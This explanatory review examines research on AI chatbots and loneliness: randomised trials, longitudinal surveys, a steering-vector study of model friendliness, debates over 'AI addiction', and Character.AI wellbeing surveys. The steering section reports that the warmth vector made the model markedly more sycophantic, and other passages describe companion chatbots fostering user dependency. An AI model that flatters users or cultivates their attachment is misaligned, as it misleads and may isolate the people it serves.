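The abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports more clearly that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. Neither voice nor personal conversation made a detectable difference to loneliness. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every group, but this correlation would look much the same whether ChatGPT made people lonely or lonely people sought out ChatGPT. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

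### The French trial

A French trial of the same length did include a comparison group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked the other participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 people took part, half in each group. That is more than 60 times as many as in the Replika trial.

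People enjoyed the conversations, but they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the group that carried on as usual. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

This is the strongest evidence so far that chatbots can increase loneliness. Participants were randomly assigned, so the result can't be due to lonelier people choosing to talk to AI more. They came from a representative sample of the French population, whereas the other trials recruited students or people who take part in online studies for money. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), listed both loneliness and real-life contact as outcomes in advance, so the researchers didn't choose these outcomes after seeing the results.

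The trial still has weaknesses. With about 6,000 people in each group, it could detect effects too small for anyone to notice in their own life, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its importance. The comparison group had no daily task, and thinking about personal matters every day for a month might lower people's spirits whether they discuss them with ChatGPT or write about them in a diary. A third group keeping a diary would have shown whether it does. Many participants presumably wouldn't have chosen to confide in AI, and people who do choose it might benefit more. Even so, most of the longer trials with a comparison group did not find the benefit suggested by a week of before-and-after measurements, and Kirk and colleagues' British trial found no improvement in wellbeing either.

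### A year of ordinary use

In a trial, researchers can have people talk to a chatbot for a month, but hardly for a year. To study longer periods, they survey the same people repeatedly and look at whether changes in chatbot use or changes in loneliness come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in twelve months.

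A single survey might show that chatbot users are lonelier, but it can't show whether they were lonely first. With several surveys, researchers can estimate two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

The first term in each equation accounts for people's tendency to stay much as they were. If b is above zero, people who used chatbots more in spring were lonelier in summer than their loneliness in spring would predict. If d is above zero, people who were lonelier in spring used chatbots more in summer than their earlier use would predict. If both are above zero, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

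Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any given time, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

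On the single question, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable trait, part of how people see themselves, and wouldn't shift much in four months. That is plausible, but the result could also be a fluke, since only one of the two measures showed the effect, and it was a single question, which is noisier than a measure with many. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger here than the evidence for the reverse, because that effect appeared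 on both measures. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

Repeated surveys also can't rule out everything that might affect both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn accounted for breakups, house moves, new relationships and becoming a parent. But someone who senses in May that a friendship is failing might start confiding in ChatGPT, then feel isolated in September when the friendship has ended. The chatbot use would have come first without causing the isolation. Folk avoids calling the pattern a "spiral" for this sort of reason, though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop.

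A study of Reddit posts has the same difficulty. Aledavood, Zhang and Saha (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, matched people who used companions such as Replika with similar people who didn't, and compared how each group's writing changed over time. Companion users wrote more about relationships, but their language also showed larger increases in signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Aalto University, in *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, calls the research one of the first causal studies of long-term use, but the study's own interviews give reason to doubt that the companions caused the change. The 18 users interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness or grief or after a breakup. If so, their posts might well have become gloomier without Replika, and matching people on their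 earlier posts can't account for a bereavement that happened afterwards.

### How can all of these results be true?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group of researchers compared chatbots with, and when they asked.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Who decided how much people used it | Loneliness among chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Stranger, YouTube or nothing | Researchers | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
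| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Daily questions only | Researchers | Lower just after each session |
| Li | 2 weeks | Fellow student or journal | Researchers set a minimum | Same as with a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Researchers set a minimum | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other kinds of chatbot use | Mostly participants | Higher among heavy users |
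| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Researchers set a minimum | Higher |
| Folk and Dunn | 1 year | Participants' earlier answers | Participants | Higher after more use, on one measure of two |

Timing alone could turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose a nightly chat lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points, roughly as it did in the week-long study, and the relief lasts for two of their sixteen waking hours. Averaged over the day, the chat is worth 0.75 points. Now suppose the habit also costs them a weekly dinner with a friend, and that this makes them one point lonelier all the time. Overall they are a quarter of a point worse off. But a researcher who asks them straight after a chat will find them five points less lonely than they used to be, and a researcher who asks the next morning will find them one point lonelier. (The two hours and the one point are invented.)

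What the chatbot is compared with matters just as much. A chatbot can be better than sitting in silence, no better than a one-sentence journal and worse than a new acquaintance. "Life as usual" is a demanding comparison for most people because it includes their friends. For someone whose usual evening is close to sitting in silence, the 15-minute experiment may be more relevant, though nobody has shown that its benefits last.

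Studies in which people choose how much to use a chatbot also tend to make chatbots look worse, because lonely people use them more. The alarming correlations in Fang and colleagues' trial therefore deserve less weight than the French result. All of these figures are averages, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) raises the possibility that the effects differ between people with many social ties and people with few.

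### Do chatbots displace human contact?

The lost dinner in that example is a case of displacement, in which chatbot use replaces time or effort spent on people. Many researchers suspect that displacement explains why chatbots can feel good and still leave people lonelier. Folk describes it as a trade-off in which someone talks to AI instead of a person, when "the person would have been a lot more rewarding".

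The French trial has the best evidence that talking to a chatbot can reduce time spent with other people. People assigned to talk to AI spent less time with friends and family than people who carried on as usual, though it is less clear why. One conversation a day can be short, and people can talk to ChatGPT on the bus, so the conversations probably didn't use up the time. It seems more likely that they made people less inclined to go out.

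A satisfying chat might lead people to eat alone more often by making them want company less. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may instead "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people slightly less inclined to call somebody or go out to dinner. In that case, low mood would come first and solitary meals would follow. The trial shows that the conversations increased both, but not which one led to the other. If satisfying conversations keep people at home, designers will make the problem worse by making a chatbot more pleasant, but if rumination is to blame, a chatbot that steers people away from brooding might help.

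Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that personal conversations in the OpenAI and MIT trial led people to say they were more inclined to discuss personal issues with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans. But in the revised analysis of the same trial, the kind of conversation had no significant effect on how much people socialised over the month. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on relationships after three weeks, and Folk and Dunn's broader measure of social connection didn't fall significantly after people used chatbots more. If displacement is real but small, studies of this size could easily have missed it.

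The evidence on displacement also relies on participants' accounts of their social lives, which may be inaccurate. Someone who has spent a month describing their problems to ChatGPT might remember eating alone more readily than someone who hasn't. Phone records or calendars would depend less on memory and could show whether people called their friends less often.

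## Can people want a chatbot more while enjoying it less?

A British trial suggests that some people can want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, although the effect was small. Participants who talked to a friendly AI model every weekday for a month found it slightly less engaging over time, but grew sadder about their conversations ending. Whether this should be called addiction is disputed, and the evidence on that question is weaker.

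### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that wanting and liking, which usually go together, can occur separately. In 1989 they and a colleague destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats made the same licking movements as healthy ones. They apparently still liked sugar but no longer wanted it enough to seek it out.

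Robinson and Berridge argued in 1993 that in addiction, repeated drug use sensitizes the brain's system for wanting, so the craving grows even if the pleasure doesn't. A smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day much more than they enjoy it.

Fading enjoyment isn't worrying by itself. Kirk and colleagues, who ran the British trial, point out that excitement fades in human relationships too, while partners grow more attached and understand each other better. They looked for a less healthy pattern, in which people become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, feeling less understood and getting no lasting benefit.

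### How to adjust a model's friendliness

To test this, the researchers needed to make a model more or less friendly while changing little else. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

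new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues found the right vector by having AI models write thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one formal. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how strongly the vector is applied. At +1 the model joked, simulated emotion and acted as though it was invested in the user. At 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and businesslike.

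Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked models with written instructions to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The same kind of request changed the scores of strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used settings between −1 and +1, but the friendlier models probably still agreed with participants more. If people became attached to them, the cause could have been warmth, validation or both.

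### A month of daily conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025, and about 90% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model with one of five levels of friendliness, from −1 to +1, and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. Half the participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered further questions a month later.

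After the first session, participants rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By session 20 the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because the friendly models' ratings had fallen by about three points over the month and the cold models' ratings had risen by slightly more. So participants came to enjoy the friendly models slightly less but still preferred them to the cold ones, though they never found the friendly models more helpful.

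Personal conversations also became less appealing. At first they were nearly three points more engaging than political ones, but averaged over the month, they were not significantly more engaging.

To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants every Friday whether they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Over the month, users of the friendly models scored 6 points higher than users of the cold ones. This sadness grew in every group, but it grew faster with friendlier models. Users of the friendly models also ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, after the researchers accounted for how inclined they had been at the start. A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

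Participants felt about 10 points more understood by the friendly models, but this feeling declined each week in all groups, and faster with friendlier models. Memory had little effect on these results.

The Friday question is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad that something is ending without craving more of it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. On earlier Fridays, they knew they would talk to it again on Monday. The increase may therefore be due more to the approaching end than to a month of growing attachment.

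Kirk and colleagues therefore tested what people would do. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and leaving at once for the same pay. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of people who had only one session. But overall, participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly models than to the cold ones. Some may have said goodbye to a cold model because they were curious about how it would respond.

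Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of +0.5, and the most effusive setting put people off. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at +0.27, so commercial models were already between Llama's normal manner and the most attractive setting. Because ratings fell over time, companies that train models on first impressions will overestimate how much people keep enjoying friendliness.

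Despite the extra attachment, users of friendly and cold models did not differ significantly in emotional or social health after a month. The emotional health score combined questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and the social health score combined those on loneliness and social connection. The trial was large enough to make a social benefit of more than about 0.13 standard deviations unlikely. That is roughly half the immediate relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues found. Friendly models improved people's mood by about three points straight after a conversation, but that effect faded too.

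These results compare friendly chatbots with cold ones, so they can't show what would have happened without a chatbot. To estimate that, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long trial with the single-session one. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had one session, by 0.16 standard deviations, while those who discussed personal matters for a month were no better or worse off. The researchers suggest that personal conversations with AI do no direct damage but take time that people could spend on something better for them. But they didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, and those who signed up for a month of daily sessions may have differed from those who signed up for a single session.

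The largest effects were on how people saw the AI. Users of friendly models rated theirs 14 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, although participants on average still thought of the AI as a tool. They were also 11 points more likely to say AI seems conscious and 5 points more likely to believe it is.

### Who wanted it more and liked it less?

Participants' average liking for the model could fall while their average sadness at stopping rose, without both changes happening to the same people. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated both trends for each participant.

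| | Sadness at stopping rose | Sadness at stopping fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

For most people, liking for the model and sadness at leaving it rose or fell together. But 23.4% liked it less and were sadder to stop, which the researchers describe as showing signs of "dependency formation". Another 12.7% enjoyed it more without becoming sadder to leave it, which the researchers call healthy satiation.

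That name is too strong for the test behind it, because the categories depend only on the direction of each trend. A person whose ratings barely moved can land in the same group as someone who was distraught. Chance would also produce a group like this. Sadness rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of people would show both. The actual figure was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together even here.

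The difference between the friendly and cold models is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. They expressed it as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology that gives how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The published statistics imply that about 26% of people with friendly models showed the dependency pattern, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. That is one more person for every 20 who used a friendly model instead of a cold one. When the researchers compared friendly models that discussed personal matters with cold models that discussed politics, they found one more for every 12. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers, and the trial didn't show that it made anyone's life worse.

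Participants who started with worse social health seemed to want AI companionship more while enjoying it less, whichever model they used. For each standard deviation of worse social health at the start, they rated the AI 2.9 points less engaging but were 3.2 points more interested in future AI companionship. They may have had fewer alternatives, since someone with nobody else to talk to might plan to use a chatbot they find dull. The social health score combines loneliness with social isolation, so it can't separate the two.

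The researchers found no evidence that lonelier people reacted more strongly to the combination of a friendly model and personal topics. They ran 104 tests of whether characteristics such as religion or income changed people's response to that combination, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Correcting for so many tests makes it easy to miss a real difference. They compared the four patterns in the table by type of model and topic but not by loneliness, so the trial doesn't show whether lonely people are more likely to become dependent.

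People who already used AI heavily were 11 points sadder about stopping than people who rarely or never used it, and 20 points more interested in future companionship.

The participants were also very different from someone who spends every evening with a Replika partner. They came from the general population, talked briefly on a fixed schedule and were paid for it. The model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the participants hadn't chosen it or given it a personality. Stronger attachments might form when people can choose a chatbot and shape its personality, but the trial can't show how often.

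### Is it addiction?

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, does not include AI addiction. It classes gambling as an addictive disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more research. These diagnoses depend mainly on whether people lose control of a habit and continue despite serious harm. Kirk and colleagues' trial could hardly have shown loss of control, because the researchers decided when people talked to the model. They also note that larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, whereas their friendliest model produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one.

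Researchers disagree about whether the term "addiction" fits chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* states that AI addiction is "widely regarded" as an emerging behavioural addiction. In 2025, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", arguing that heavy use isn't a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress and damage to someone's life. A student might use ChatGPT for six hours a day to meet a dissertation deadline without having a disorder.

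The question is hard to answer partly because researchers use the same words for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that defined addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping, and another that emphasised a feeling of "incompleteness" when AI is unavailable. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes separating dependence on AI in general from an inability to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. Someone who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline would probably be content with Gemini, but someone grieving for a particular companion would not. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome.

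Some people describe losing control of their chatbot use. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who considered themselves addicted. They described being unable to stop thinking about a chatbot, becoming anxious when they tried to quit, and neglecting work or relationships. One poster reported chest pain when away from the AI. Some were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, while others were hooked on role-play or on asking endless questions. These posts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether another condition, such as anxiety, causes it.

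*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis of Reddit, examined the roles that AI companions play in people's lives. It extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions from 248,830 posts and checked them for six signs of addiction, based on a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation, using something to change one's mood, needing more of it, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Romantic companions were often associated with changing one's mood (38%). Disruption to daily life was more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), even though people also credited them with practical benefits such as personal growth.

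That result is a reason not to assume that only romantic chatbots cause trouble. But each sign on its own is weak evidence of addiction. People also call friends to change their mood, and that isn't usually considered a symptom. Agarwal and colleagues also relabelled "needing more of it" as "attachment to chatbot", which makes affection look more like addiction than it is. The posts they took from the Character.AI forum were all popular ones, which may be more dramatic than most.

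Surveys can include people who have no problem to report. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps. Those who relied on the apps too much tended to be lonelier and more afraid of social judgement, but they also reported greater wellbeing benefits from the AI relationship. This doesn't look like wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less, although a single survey can't show how their enjoyment had changed.

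Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed people for longer, resurveying 114 American adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some had used AI daily for social and emotional purposes. Participants had said why they used AI at the end of the experiment. In the follow-up survey, they completed a ten-item scale of problematic use, including items on preoccupation with AI, lost sleep and hiding their use from others.

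People who had reported any social or escapist motive for using AI scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale a year later. Wanting to use AI for entertainment or practical tasks also predicted higher scores. For all these motives, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for more of the link than frequency of use did.

Some of that link comes from how the scale defines problematic use. It counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of the problem, so people who use AI to manage their feelings are likely to score higher even if they have no trouble stopping. Suh and colleagues also left out the scale's questions about irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. Those two questions are among the best for separating addiction from a fondness for AI.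 The researchers didn't measure problematic use at the start of the year, so some participants may already have had the problem.

Loneliness at the start didn't predict problematic use a year later (the correlation was 0.03), but people who reported more problematic use were lonelier at the time (0.29). Problematic use might have made them lonelier, or they might have become lonely during the year and turned to AI. Older participants reported more problematic use than younger ones, although young adults are more likely to use chatbots for company.

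The original experiment is somewhat reassuring. People told to use AI for social and emotional purposes every day for five weeks did not score significantly higher a year later than people who had carried on as normal. But only seven of the 114 scored above the middle of the scale, and people with mental health conditions had been more likely to drop out. With so few serious cases, the follow-up provides little evidence about people who try to stop and can't.

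## Are isolated people more drawn to chatbots, and do they fare worse?

People with few close relationships seem slightly more likely than others to use chatbots for companionship, but there is little good evidence that the same amount of use harms them more. Isolated people could still fare worse as a group if companionship use had the same slightly negative effect on everyone's happiness and they did more of it. It would then make sense to discourage heavy use by anyone. If isolated people reacted worse than others to the same amount of use, they would need specific protection, but if they reacted better, keeping chatbots from them could do harm.

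Statisticians call the second kind of effect moderation, which here would mean that the number of close relationships someone has changes how strongly their chatbot use is linked to their wellbeing.

### Two hypotheses from the early internet

Psychologists asked the same questions about the internet in the 1990s. Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access in 1995 and 1996. In 1998 they reported that family members who went online more had become lonelier, more depressed and less socially involved over their first 12 to 18 months online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) followed up 208 of the participants and found most of these effects had faded. In the later period, people who used the internet more did not become lonelier, and their symptoms of depression declined.

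Kiesler and colleagues also set out two opposing hypotheses about who would benefit. The social compensation hypothesis is that people who are introverted or lack support gain most, because they can find company and advice online that they can't find nearby. On this view, people with good relationships may lose out if they neglect close friends for strangers. The rich-get-richer hypothesis is that sociable people gain most, because they have friends to write to and the social skills to make new ones.

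To test these ideas, the researchers recruited 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television, and surveyed them three times in a year. They had planned an experiment in which half the computer buyers got free internet service and the other half got $225. But within six months 84% of the second group had gone online, so the researchers had to compare people who chose to use the internet more with people who chose to use it less. Extraverts who used it more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier.

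The evidence about social support was much thinner. People with more support gained more from the internet only in communication with their family and skill with computers, neither of which measures loneliness. Yet *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2001), the journal version, says in its abstract that internet use predicted "worse outcomes for introverts and those with less support", and Carnegie Mellon News (2001) repeated the claim. There was slightly better evidence that people with less support used the internet differently. They were a little more likely to visit chat rooms or try to meet new people online (a correlation of −0.11 with support).

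Isolated people could meet others in a 1990s chat room. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) points out that an AI companion doesn't give them a way to meet people. If chatbots compensate for a lack of friends, they have to do so through the conversations themselves.

### Who uses Character.AI for company?

Kraut also worked on the main study of these questions among companion chatbot users. In *The Rise of AI Companions: How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and paid an extra $20 to those who donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

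The researchers measured isolation with two questions adapted from the Lubben scale, which asked how many relatives and how many friends participants could talk to about private matters. If they scored the answers from 1 to 6, as they did for a matching question about chatbots, the average participant had about four such people, and someone one standard deviation below the average had about two. The results are therefore better evidence about the difference between having two confidants and having four than about people who have none.

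They identified companionship use in three ways. Only 11.8% of participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.1% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". For people who donated chats, the researchers also had AI models work out what share of the conversations was for companionship. The first version of the study gives these estimates:

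| | Main reason | Own description | Donated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in companionship use with a larger network | −0.03 | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Link between companionship use and wellbeing | −0.47 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| Change in that link with a larger network | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

The top row shows who is drawn to chatbots for company. The researchers probably measured network size in standard deviations, judging by the size of the coefficients. If so, someone with a network one standard deviation smaller than average was about three percentage points more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots (roughly 15% instead of 12%). The difference is small and was statistically significant on only one of the three measures.

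Other characteristics mattered more. Non-binary participants were 19 points more likely than women to name companionship as their main reason. Single people were five points less likely than people with partners to name it, the opposite of what you would expect if a lack of company were the main attraction. People with smaller networks also did not use Character.AI more intensively.

People with smaller social networks were more willing to confide in chatbots, by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less for each standard deviation decrease in network size. But the questions measured how comfortable people felt, and most were about being more open or less embarrassed with a chatbot. One statement was "I feel less shy when communicating with a character chatbot". Agreement fits the theory that isolated people fear rejection, but it doesn't show how much they actually disclose.

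The study also can't show whether isolated people are more likely to start using companion chatbots, because everyone in it already used one. Participants had to have used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. The three-character minimum would have excluded someone who had spent a year talking to only one character.

Evidence from outside Character.AI also suggests that people with weaker relationships are drawn to chatbots. Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later, and SmarterArticles cites a survey in which 90% of 1,006 student Replika users reported loneliness. Both studies measured how people felt about their relationships, not how isolated they were.

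### Why do companionship users report lower wellbeing?

In the revised manuscript, participants who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point wellbeing scale than other participants. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether these participants were unhappy before they turned to the chatbot for companionship.

The wellbeing scale makes that especially likely, because half of it measures people's social lives. Its six statements, listed in the supplement to the published study, include "I feel lonely", "There are people who give me support and encouragement" and one about belonging to a community. Someone who joined Character.AI because they had nobody to talk to would have scored poorly before using it.

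The category of companionship use is also broad. It includes "using chatbots to strengthen social interactions with other people", so a shy person who practised small talk before a party could count alongside someone who had stopped going to parties. In the donated chats, the AI models had to distinguish real confidences from role-play, and may sometimes have failed. One summary filed under emotional and social support describes a user who wants the strength to "carry on their legacy" in "an ongoing conflict", which sounds a lot like role-play as a fantasy character.

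In the first version's estimates, companionship users who used chatbots intensively were about as happy as those who used them lightly, although one of its headings reads "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being". Each extra unit of intensity went with a change in wellbeing of −0.01 points for companionship users and +0.29 points for people who used chatbots mainly for other reasons. The difference between the two groups grew by 0.30 points per unit, almost entirely because the other users seemed happier the more they used chatbots.

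Self-disclosure shows a more worrying pattern. Among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, wellbeing was 0.07 points higher for each unit of willingness to confide, which was not statistically significant. Among companionship users, it was 0.31 points lower (0.07 − 0.38), so those most willing to confide were the least happy. But low wellbeing may also lead people to confide, since people in trouble have more to talk about. About 18% of the conversations that the researchers classed as highly self-disclosing involved suicidal thoughts, which few people would have had only because of a chatbot.

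Both differences were significant only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots, not when they relied on people's own descriptions.

### Does having a small network make the link worse?

To find out whether isolated companionship users fare worse, researchers need to compare two gaps: the difference in wellbeing between companionship users and other users among people with small networks, and the same difference among people with large ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated an equation of this form, along with adjustments for age, gender and other characteristics:

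wellbeing = a + b × companionship + c × network + d × companionship × network

The first version estimated that, among people with average-sized networks, those who gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot had wellbeing 0.22 lower than everyone else. The gap was 0.07 smaller for each standard deviation increase in network size, so it was 0.29 for people one standard deviation below average and 0.15 for people one standard deviation above.

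That would mean isolated people fare slightly worse, but the estimate of d is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.28 in the revised manuscript. If d were 0.28, companionship use would be associated with half a point less wellbeing for people with small networks and with almost no difference for people with large ones. If d were −0.14, people with large networks would fare worse. The p-value was .51, so if d were zero, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about half the time.

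Because a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference, the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 6.55, meaning the data were about six and a half times as likely if network size made no difference as if it did. This is moderate evidence against the idea that isolated people fare worse. But a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the researchers expected, and only about 130 participants gave companionship as their main reason, so a modest difference could still exist.

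The abstract of the first version says companionship use is associated with lower wellbeing, particularly when people "lack strong human social support", but the results section calls this interaction between companionship use and social support "negligible". The new title is more careful because it no longer says that relationships with chatbots "influence" wellbeing.

The publicity described the findings less carefully. Stanford HAI's press release said that intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor wellbeing, most strongly when they mainly wanted companionship. It also gave the number of chat donors as 244, the figure from the study's first version, but the published study's supplement gives 237. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* added a summary saying that people with limited networks "felt more lonely after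 seeking emotional support from chatbots", but a survey that questions people only once can't show whether their loneliness changed. ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) likewise said that these relationships may reinforce loneliness, particularly for people with limited networks.

### Intense use and small networks

The press release seems to refer to a different result, about how intensively people used Character.AI for any purpose. More intense use went with higher wellbeing overall (0.25 in the revised manuscript), and the link became weaker as networks grew (−0.11). If both predictors are in standard deviations:

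change in wellbeing per unit of intensity = 0.25 − 0.11 × network

The association between intense use and wellbeing is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average in size, and 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14 for someone whose network is one standard deviation above. Intense use was therefore associated with better wellbeing for both, and more strongly for the person with fewer confidants.

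The first version's estimate for network size itself, 0.51, makes it possible to predict the wellbeing of four kinds of user. These figures are points above or below the average on the seven-point scale:

| | Light use | Intense use |
|---|---|---|
| **Small network** | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| **Large network** | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Light and intense use mean one standard deviation below and above average. People with small networks who used chatbots intensively had below-average wellbeing, so the press release is right in a sense. But they had much higher wellbeing than people with small networks who used chatbots lightly. The release also says the correlation was strongest among people who mainly wanted companionship. Testing that would require combining network size, intensity and companionship in one analysis, which the tables in the first version don't do.

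In the table, isolated people appear to benefit, as social compensation predicts, but this is no better as evidence of benefit than the half-point gap is as evidence of harm. Isolated people who found Character.AI useless had probably left within a month, so the survey would have missed them. Those who stayed and used it heavily may be the ones it suited. People with large networks were also happier to begin with, which left less room for their scores to rise.

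The intensity scale is also a problem because only two of its seven items, daily minutes and the number of chatbots people can confide in, measure how much they use chatbots. The others include being proud to tell people about using chatbots and being sorry if they were no longer available. A happy person who plays Dungeons & Dragons with a chatbot and proudly tells their friends could easily score higher than an unhappy person who talks to one for longer. Among people who donated chats, more intense use wasn't associated with higher wellbeing.

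The researchers use "social compensation" in a slightly different sense from Kiesler and colleagues, which may have contributed to the confusion. They count the finding that people with smaller networks turn to chatbots for company as support for the hypothesis. The original version also required those people to benefit more than others, which doesn't follow from their turning to chatbots.

### Do AI companions help the rich get richer?

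Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, applied the rich-get-richer hypothesis to chatbots in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles, they argue that people with strong relationships use AI companions to supplement those relationships, for instance by rehearsing a hard conversation or calming down until a friend is free. They argue that isolated people are more likely to use an AI companion instead of human company, and over time may lose social skills through lack of practice, which the researchers call "social deskilling".

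The paper offers a framework based on earlier studies and reports no new data. Its account of why people might end up better or worse off is plausible, and Character.AI users describe both outcomes in comments reproduced in the supplement to the published study. One said the chatbots had made them "better at social interaction in awkward situations", while another said they had stopped making friends and become very lonely. A third wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore", so people who have close relationships can lose them too. Such comments can't show which outcome is more common among isolated people.

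The framework predicts that companionship use should look worse for people with small networks, but the Character.AI study found no clear sign of that. The study isn't a fair test of social deskilling, though, because it was a single survey and skills might take years to fade. It also put people who use chatbots to improve their dealings with others in the same category as people who use them instead of friends. A proper test would need to separate these two groups and follow both over time.

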